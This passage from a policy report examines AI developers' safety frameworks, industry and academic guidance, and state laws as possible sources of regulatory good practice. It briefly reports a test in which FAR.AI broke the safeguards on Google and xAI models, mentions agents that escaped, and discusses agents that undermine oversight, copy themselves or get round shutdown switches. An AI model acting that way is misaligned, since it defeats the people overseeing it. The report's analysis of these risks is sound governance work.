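The Forum provides only the industry's part of this arrangement. The AI Security Institute could provide much of the expertise that HSE brought, but it has no power to inspect a developer without the developer's consent.

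### Independence and the developers' reply

The companies that a regulator would judge also fund the Forum and fill its board. This can weaken the documents even if the companies act in good faith, because a group that works by consensus tends to settle on what every member can accept. The members have different businesses. Meta, for example, has released models for others to download, and it cannot monitor people who run them on their own computers. Meta would therefore find it difficult to accept a firm rule on monitoring, whereas every member could accept a statement that developers "may" monitor users.

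The founding companies, along with philanthropists, also helped to pay for the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of outside research that the Forum now manages. The fund supported a 322-question test of whether models can help with difficult virology. Nothing suggests that the companies shaped the results, but a regulator should know about their funding, just as it should know about Meta's stake in Scale AI.

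The developers can fairly reply that they see how users attack their models and which safeguards fail, while an outside author mostly sees published research. Since March 2025 the Forum's members have also had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An official who wrote a rule on filters without this knowledge might require something that attackers already know how to defeat. Trade-body guidance is also normal in safety regulation, as Buncefield shows.

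This is a strong argument for letting developers write the first draft, but it doesn't justify letting them decide how much risk the public should tolerate. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that decisions on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit require "inclusive public discourse".

Forum membership also does not guarantee strong safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test in which FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. The safeguards on the Anthropic and OpenAI models held, but FAR.AI broke those on a Google model and an xAI model for under $300 each. Google had helped found the Forum three years earlier, while xAI was not on its member list.

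### What would make the documents recognisable

Firmer wording would be the easiest change. The Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. It could instead write: "The developer must give its testers at least the access, time and tools of the attackers it has identified, and must record any shortfall." Two assessors could then check compliance against the same records, and the developers whose practice the Forum described would find it hard to argue that the requirement is impracticable.

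Outside reviewers would have to see the text before publication and be able to insist on changes. The Buncefield group included trade unions and regulators among its authors, whereas the Forum asks the public for comments on a finished text and then consults its members about them. If AISI and some independent researchers joined the drafting, and their disagreements were recorded, the regulator that takes HSE's role for frontier AI would have much less to redo.

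The Forum would also need to show that its members follow the documents. It could publish a yearly table of each company's practices, and an outside body could check a sample. Reporting already varies between members. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with an outside standard, and found that each included useful details that the others left out. Earlier that year, in March, the Forum had published its own brief on what to report from biological tests.

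Three Forum members may soon move towards firmer rules through another organisation. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body's standards would cover pre-release model testing, incident reporting and certification of outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

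Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. But FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but are going ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support. Nobody has yet set out what the new body could do to a member that broke its rules.

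## Developers' published safety frameworks

The planned standards body does not exist yet, so the most detailed promises about frontier safeguards are still in individual developers' safety frameworks. California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has four steps, and most other frameworks follow a similar sequence:

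1. The company defines a dangerous capability in advance. One of OpenAI's is meaningful help to a novice in making a known biological weapon.
2. It tests new frontier models for that capability. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score that it has chosen beforehand as a warning sign, and can follow up with slower studies such as laboratory trials. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals could hide what the model can do.
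3. If the model has the capability, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well each safeguard must work.
4. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

Suppose the warning score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is 60 per cent, and a new model scores 72 per cent. The advisory group does not have to conclude that the model is dangerous, because it weighs all the evidence. It could ask for a trial with novices and find that the model's advice barely helped them. That flexibility is sensible while the tests are crude, but an outsider who knew only the score could not predict the group's conclusion.

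### From the first policies to a dozen

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version in December. Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety* dates the first version of the company's framework to 17 May 2024.

Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have joined since. Signatories promised to publish a framework setting the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately mitigated it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

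METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They came from the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and from Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) named six signatories, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, that had promised a framework but not published one.

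The count of twelve is a year old and probably too low, because California's requirement took effect in January 2026 and signatories of the EU Code must write a framework. Counting documents has also become harder because Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second framework, written for regulators, alongside the voluntary one.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for help with biological weapons. The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025 with the latest versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

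| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat | "Tracked": help to actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
| Higher threshold | The model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could make a novel weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | "Critical": the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does all the engineering without human help | "Critical": help to the same actors that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
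| Safeguards at the lower threshold | Filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", controls on who gets exemptions, and a constant search for jailbreaks | Protection against misuse and theft that meets OpenAI's "High" standard | Whatever measures bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Safeguards at the higher threshold | Protection at least as strong, over a wider range of uses | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same process, plus a safety case and security somewhat above RAND's level two |
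| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | "The appropriate governance function" |

Google and OpenAI use the label "Critical" differently. Google's "Critical" level concerns actors with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's "High" level than to OpenAI's "Critical" one. A model that could guide a novice to a known pathogen might therefore be "Critical" at Google and "High" at OpenAI. Comparing companies by the names of their levels would mislead a regulator.

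Assessors could also disagree about whether a model had reached any of these levels. One assessor might call an uplift of 7 percentage points on a single laboratory step "meaningful" help, and another might not, because a novice would still have to complete ten other steps. None of the three companies attaches a figure to the word it uses.

The companies are more careful about what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for its higher threshold. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual rise in risk that Ziosi and colleagues warned about, at least when a company is deciding whether a model is dangerous.

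Anthropic's commitment on safeguards gives an auditor the most to check, because the company promises never to let them fall below the standard of an existing system. An auditor with access to the original filters could run the same attacks on the old and new versions and compare the results. Anthropic also set a public goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which reward people for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters. The goal is specific, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

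OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard case by case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 version, objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair for the "High" level, but the "Critical" level has a much firmer rule that requires OpenAI to stop.

None of the three frameworks gives an outsider a veto over release. Anthropic goes furthest towards outside scrutiny by requiring an independent review of its published risk reports in some circumstances, and the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI works with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants outside testing and good testers are available.

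### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent against 65 criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises score higher than statements of what a company "may" do. Stelling had also led the earlier comparison of company documents with the draft EU Code.

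The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Identification covers how a company finds risks, and analysis covers how it sets limits and measures risk against them. Treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
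| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
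| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of all peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row is the most useful to a regulator. The team took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and averaged them using its weights. For example, if one company scores 75 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 25 and 50, their averages are 42.5 and 37.5. A company that copied the better provision for each criterion would average 62.5. Across all 65 criteria, such a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent.

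This matters for the ALARP test because a developer cannot easily call a promise impracticable when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero, even though companies can appoint one without any scientific advance.

Copying peers would help much less with setting limits on risk. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and none of the twelve frameworks states a tolerable level of biological risk. No company published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified.

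The scores have serious limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure what a company has written, not what it does. xAI, for example, scored points for promising to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Companies also earn points for having a threshold even if it is far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The team discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

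Small differences in rank mean little. If all the criteria had equal weight, moving one score from 25 to 50 per cent would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. AI Lab Watch, a rival assessment that looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

The benchmark is also aspirational, so 34 per cent does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. The score is for a version of the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

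### Promises that depend on competitors

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause the development and deployment of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to do this regardless of what its competitors do.

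Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

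Three conditional promises replaced the old one:

- If Anthropic has a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
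- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover a close race against careless competitors, when Anthropic would lose most by pausing and when a pause is perhaps most needed. In cases they do not cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, although it could reply that they let each company define an intolerable risk. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic still promises to keep its current protections regardless of what others do.

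OpenAI's and Google's frameworks had already taken competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

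Google has no such minimum. It may consider which models are already public when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If those models are as capable as Google's and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It adds that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

This reasoning has some force under ALARP, because a safeguard's benefit is the harm it actually prevents. Suppose a filter would stop 80 people a year from getting dangerous help, but 70 of them could get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. The filter then prevents only 10 cases at the same cost. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody installs a filter and all 80 people get help. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every developer in its market to install the filter, though it could do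 little about models that people can download from elsewhere.

The public reaction to Anthropic's change was mixed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow development without regulators' help. Blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises were worthless. That conclusion goes too far, but a regulator could not rely on a safeguard that the company can withdraw by rewriting its own policy.

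Anthropic has since gone beyond what it promised. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company can evidently hold back on its own, although delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting research for as long as necessary.

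### Moving thresholds

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions loosened it. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the deadline to six months because Anthropic thought the shorter one led to rushed work. That explanation is plausible, but HSE would not let a factory extend its own inspection interval after missing a deadline. Other framework changes have been stricter. Google, for example, raised its recommended security for the critical biological level from about RAND's level two to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

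Even a threshold with a number can be hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers automated AI research, and the company counts it as met if, among other conditions, AI progress is twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI. In August, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR then examined the unredacted evidence and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

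The newsletter writer Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Two competent assessors with the same evidence had been unable to settle the matter, even with a numerical test. The review was still useful because it showed the public that the company's verdict was a close call. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

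On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level. The company's firmest rule, set out in its 2025 framework, calls for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The framework does not specify those safeguards, and OpenAI later released the model. An outsider would need to see OpenAI's internal records to judge whether it had followed the rule.

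### What American law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into effect and comply with it. The framework must cover topics such as thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. If a company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

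The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could cite NIST's guidance, ISO/IEC 42001 or a Frontier Model Forum report. But the law does not specify which standards to use or how closely to follow them, so a short, vague description might be enough. The requirement is also somewhat circular, because the developers' own frameworks are among the best evidence of what the industry agrees on.

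Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is small for companies this large. The law also gives companies an incentive to make weak promises, because it penalises them for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one.

The law may explain why companies now keep two sets of documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and its voluntary policy leaves legal requirements to such documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A regulator would have to check which document contains a promise, since a promise in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable.

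Law has also widened the range of risks that the companies cover. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU Code makes compulsory.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

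The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it makes the future of both statutes less certain. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord has since encouraged companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. He also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how fast developers can advance the frontier.

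### Do the common elements amount to good practice?

Developers' safety frameworks best fit the last source on HSE's list, which is unwritten practice that is well defined and established in the sector. Although the frameworks are written, they fit here because no representative body agreed them.

Developers' frameworks already share many elements, at least on paper. In METR's comparison, all twelve included safeguards on deployment, and eleven included protection for model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting deployment. Eight had conditions for halting development, although that count included the version of Anthropic's policy with the old pause commitment. Only seven included a plan to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests, and capability thresholds mean little without such a plan.

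Developers broadly agree that they should test whether a model helps with biological weapons and, if it does, add safeguards before release, but they disagree on how much help is too much and how strong the safeguards must be. A regulator could therefore recognise the process of setting a threshold, testing against it, adding safeguards and documenting the decision as established practice, but not the level of protection that results.

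An obvious objection to judging a developer against its own framework is that it could comply by writing an easy one, or by revising a hard one when it became inconvenient. Anthropic partly accepts this. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different views of good risk management, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

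A regulator could judge companies against the strongest provision that any developer has adopted on each subject, rather than judging each company by its own framework. SaferAI selected provisions this way for its 54 per cent figure. The regulator could then ask the other developers why they cannot do the same. Anthropic would have to match OpenAI on identifying risks, and most of the industry would have to match Anthropic on governance. No company would control the standard, and at least one developer would already have adopted each provision.

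This reply shows that the safeguards are feasible, but not that they are adequate. The best biological safeguard in the industry could still be too weak, and HSE's approach does not require other firms to match the most careful ones. The regulator would have to evaluate each provision before applying it to every firm.

The regulator would also have to avoid discouraging companies from making strict promises. If every strict promise became the minimum for the whole industry, developers would have a reason to publish vaguer ones. The regulator could reduce that risk by inspecting what developers do, since a company can easily delete a sentence from its framework but would find it harder to hide a safeguard it already uses.

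## Guidance from civil-society bodies and universities

A regulator that did not want to start from the developers' own promises could use guidance written outside the companies. Two documents are detailed enough to consider, one from Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together companies, academics, campaigners and media organisations, and one from the University of California, Berkeley.

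### How Partnership on AI wrote its guidance

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016, and universities and campaign groups joined later. PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* called on companies to develop shared rules for large models together with civil society and academia. The result was *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which it launched in London on 24 October, three days before the UK government published its catalogue. In its announcement, Partnership on AI (2023) credited experts from Meta and Microsoft, among others, alongside academics and civil society. The public could comment on the guidance until January 2024.

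The guidance has 22 guidelines. The early ones apply before training, when a developer should disclose its planned tests and risk controls. Later ones cover monitoring and retiring the model. The guidelines generally list baseline practices, which are suggested minimums, and recommended practices that go further. Seven deal with wider effects on society, such as the treatment of people who label training data.

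The Partnership on AI website shows developers the guidelines for the type of model (specialised, advanced or frontier) and type of release they select. Release types range from closed development to publishing the weights. An openly released music generator gets 10 guidelines, while a frontier model available only through the developer's own service gets all 22.

### A frontier model with open weights

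A developer that wants to publish the weights of its best model must first decide whether the model is "frontier", which PAI defines as a significant advance on the current state of the art. PAI's examples of the "advanced" category are GPT-4 and Claude, which were among the best models of 2023. However, a model may also count as frontier if its provider lets it carry out commands or act in the real world, as many ordinary AI agents now do. If a model does not fit neatly into one category, the developer should choose the more capable one.

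PAI advises against publishing the weights of a frontier model straight away. It recommends starting with a staged release and restricted access until the developer has demonstrated adequate safeguards. All 22 guidelines apply during this period, so the developer lets outside researchers test the model, restricts unsafe uses, monitors its use, reports incidents and sets criteria for withdrawing it.

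Most of these controls stop working once the weights are public, so the decision to publish depends on what counts as "adequate". PAI's summary gives no test for that. Six months of restricted access without an incident is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish, because it may show only that the developer's filters worked.

PAI suggests a better test in its guidance for specialised models. Before release, a red team checks whether people could later get round the safety features, for example by retraining the model. PAI lists this as a recommended practice, above the minimum. A regulator could make it compulsory for any frontier model whose weights a developer plans to publish.

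PAI expanded the guidance in November 2024 after the public comments. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also covers companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, and focuses particularly on open models. PAI's list of its work on *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has no entries after November 2024. PAI had planned yearly case examples of companies applying the guidance, but the list contains only workshops and analyses, with no developer's report of using it. Meta and Microsoft helped develop the text, but this does not show that their engineers follow it.

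### The Berkeley profile

Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* has eight authors, six of them from the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. In NIST's terms, a profile adapts a general framework to a particular technology or sector. The Berkeley profile goes through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework item by item, identifies the parts that matter most for general-purpose models and adds its own advice. A supporting document maps the profile to ISO/IEC 23894 and the EU AI Act.

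The profile makes up for NIST's focus on a system's intended use by telling developers to also identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as getting help with biological weapons.

Nine steps have high priority, and the authors regard them as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile:

1. Check the other steps before deciding to go ahead with a major stage of development or release.
2. Take responsibility for the risks that the organisation is best placed to assess and manage.
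3. Set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks.
4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and their effects.
5. Identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm.
6. Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses.
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.
8. Reduce risk throughout the model's life, through measures such as independent audits and staged release.
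9. Report the risks to users, regulators and others affected.

### What the profile says about unacceptable risk

The third step matters most for a regulator, because HSE also treats some risks as unacceptable. Under the profile, a developer should not accept a "substantial probability" of severe or catastrophic outcomes that it has not adequately mitigated. It should consider both its own tolerance for risk and what society widely regards as unacceptable. For frontier models, it should consider leaving a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. The profile repeats NIST's advice that developers should safely stop development and deployment while catastrophic risks are present.

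Under the profile, for example, a developer should not build an AI agent that could seriously harm people through manipulation if there is a substantial chance that the agent will not follow human intentions and nobody can adequately prevent or detect this. The profile does not give a number for "substantial", so one assessor might stop the project at a 1-in-1,000 chance and another only at 1 in 20.

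*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) helps explain why a numerical threshold is missing. Risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions, so the paper recommends thresholds that reflect a model's capabilities, where people use it and how likely different outcomes are. This is sensible, but it leaves a regulator with more to judge than a numerical threshold would.

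The profile is more exact about training. It recommends increasing the computing power used for frontier models only in steps, for example by at most tripling it each time, and testing the model after each step. A developer going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would need at least three steps, and an auditor could check them in the training records. But better training methods can make a model more capable without extra computing power, so the limit addresses only one source of sudden jumps in capability.

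The profile also recommends that developers consider stopping models from learning freely on the live web, and suggests blocking web forms and giving systems only the access they need. Berkeley published the profile in January 2025, well over a year before OpenAI's agents escaped, so an inquiry could cite it alongside the UK catalogue.

On open weights, the Berkeley profile largely agrees with PAI. A developer should start with a staged release, and the most capable models should get the longest and deepest evaluations. The developer may compare its model with other open models, so a model that trails the closed leaders can still count as frontier. But the profile asks only for a "sufficient" period without substantial harm and a "sufficient" level of confidence. Its example is xAI, which released Grok-1 in stages before publishing the weights, though the profile was written without knowledge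 of what safety tests xAI had run.

### Tests on real models, and a new profile for agents

In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of the guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. For each step, they rated the developer's fulfilment of the guidance as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information. They applied the guidance after the companies had built the models and used only public information, so the ratings partly reflect how much each company published.

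The test shows that outsiders can use the steps to examine a real developer, but not whether different outsiders would reach the same verdict. Checking that would require a second team to rate the same models separately, which would take little effort to arrange. Nine steps and four models give 36 ratings, enough to reveal which steps cause the most disagreement.

The newest version found is 1.1, from January 2025, which CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes as the first annual update. The team tested it on newer models and reported the results separately. The team thought it did not yet know enough about agents to give much practical advice, so it left the subject for later. In February 2026 the Berkeley centre published a separate profile for agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*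 (2026).

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) agrees that the agent profile identifies real risks, such as agents that undermine oversight or copy themselves, but objects that the proposed controls assume these problems won't occur. A shutdown switch, for instance, offers little protection against an agent that can rewrite the rules for using it. The general profile also recommends emergency shutdown, though it acknowledges that an advanced system might get round an off-switch.

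### The MIT catalogue of mitigations

A team led from MIT has built a database of proposed measures, without judging which are good enough. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025. They grouped the measures from four documents, tested the grouping on another document and revised it. They did this three times.

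| Category | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | Testing, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management, board committees |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Incident reports, documentation |
| Technical and security | 101 | Protection of weights, content filters |
| Unclassified | 16 | "Safety culture", avoiding hype |

The team had hoped AI assistants would save time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the project, reports that the assistants missed some measures, merged others and invented a few, so people had to check the results. The team plans a more systematic review.

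More than half of the 831 measures come from four of the 13 documents: NIST's generative AI profile, the UK catalogue, the Berkeley profile and a draft of the EU Code. PAI's guidance is not among the 13. The counts show how often a measure appears, which is a poor guide to its value. Staged deployment, for example, accounts for only 8 of the measures, though it is central to both PAI's and Berkeley's advice on open weights.

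Saeri and colleagues did not assess how well the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another, all of which an ALARP assessment needs. The database is still useful to a developer that has applied all the recognised good practice and must look for further measures. The developer could start with the 101 technical measures, since HSE prefers engineering controls to procedures.

### Independence and the cost of breadth

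PAI has the closest ties to the industry. Technology companies founded it and have helped fund it, and some of them would have to follow its guidance. But academics and campaigners also took part, which makes it more independent than the Frontier Model Forum.

Two philanthropic bodies, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded Berkeley's work. Their main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, but nothing suggests that this affected the text. More than 100 people, including developers, gave feedback, but the researchers decided what to write.

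Researchers at two universities and a non-profit wrote the MIT catalogue, and none of its 13 source documents comes from a developer. Funding also matters less because the catalogue contains no endorsements, although the choice of documents could still bias it.

PAI's wide membership makes precise rules harder to agree on. If a draft had required developers to wait 12 months before publishing a frontier model's weights, companies that release open models and academics who study them might have found that too long, while campaigners worried about weapons might have found it too short. All of them could have accepted a vaguer requirement for "adequate safeguards".

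Wide consultation can still produce specific guidance. PAI's baseline for data workers is pay above the local living wage, which an auditor can check. Other organisations had already worked out living wages, so PAI's participants only had to agree to use them. They had no comparable figure for the strength of a safeguard. Berkeley also consulted widely but did not need everyone's consent, which may be why it could suggest a threefold limit on computing power.

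### How private guidance gains authority

Britain's wiring rules show that a private document can gain authority from a standards body, a regulator and customers. A society of electrical engineers first published the rules in 1882, with no legal force. They became a British Standard, BS 7671, in 1992. HSE now advises that following the standard is likely to satisfy the relevant parts of the Electricity at Work Regulations, and building contracts routinely require it.

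Neither PAI's guidance nor Berkeley's appears close to becoming recognised good practice. The clearest official uptake is that the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists PAI's guidance, which helps people find it but does not oblige anyone to use it. In November 2024, PAI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* argued that the EU could learn from PAI's work. The EU Code shares some of PAI's ideas, such as outside evaluation, but so does the UK catalogue, so the overlap is not evidence that the EU took them from PAI.

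The Berkeley profile describes itself as "soft law" that regulators can consider when they write binding rules. Ziosi and colleagues class it as a proposal by individual researchers, separate from government initiatives. The clearest borrowing so far has been by the profile from government guidance, with version 1.1 adding material from NIST's generative AI profile.

Neither document fits HSE's list of sources well, because PAI does not represent a single industry or occupation and the Berkeley team represents only itself. But a regulator with HSE's power to approve part of a code could approve just the retraining test from PAI or the stepwise training rule from Berkeley.

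Developers could also give the guidance legal force by committing to follow it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that promised in its framework to follow Berkeley's nine steps could be fined for ignoring them.

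## The International AI Safety Report as a record of the state of the art

The International AI Safety Report surveys research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and which safeguards exist. It has much wider official backing than the guidance from Berkeley or Partnership on AI, but it gives developers almost no instructions, so nobody could comply with it. It would be useful to a regulator as evidence of what developers knew, or should have known, at a given date.

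### Mandate and review

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support an independent, international report on the science of frontier AI. Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The first full edition came out in January 2025. The reports of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired it, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) by Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

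Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then read a full draft. The writers decided which comments to accept, so developers could object to the text but had no power to block it.

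The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists a panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. China nominated a member, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not on the list. Panel members gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

Two shorter "Key Updates" came out between the editions, in October and November 2025, and the November one dealt with safeguards. No update appears to have followed the February 2026 edition.

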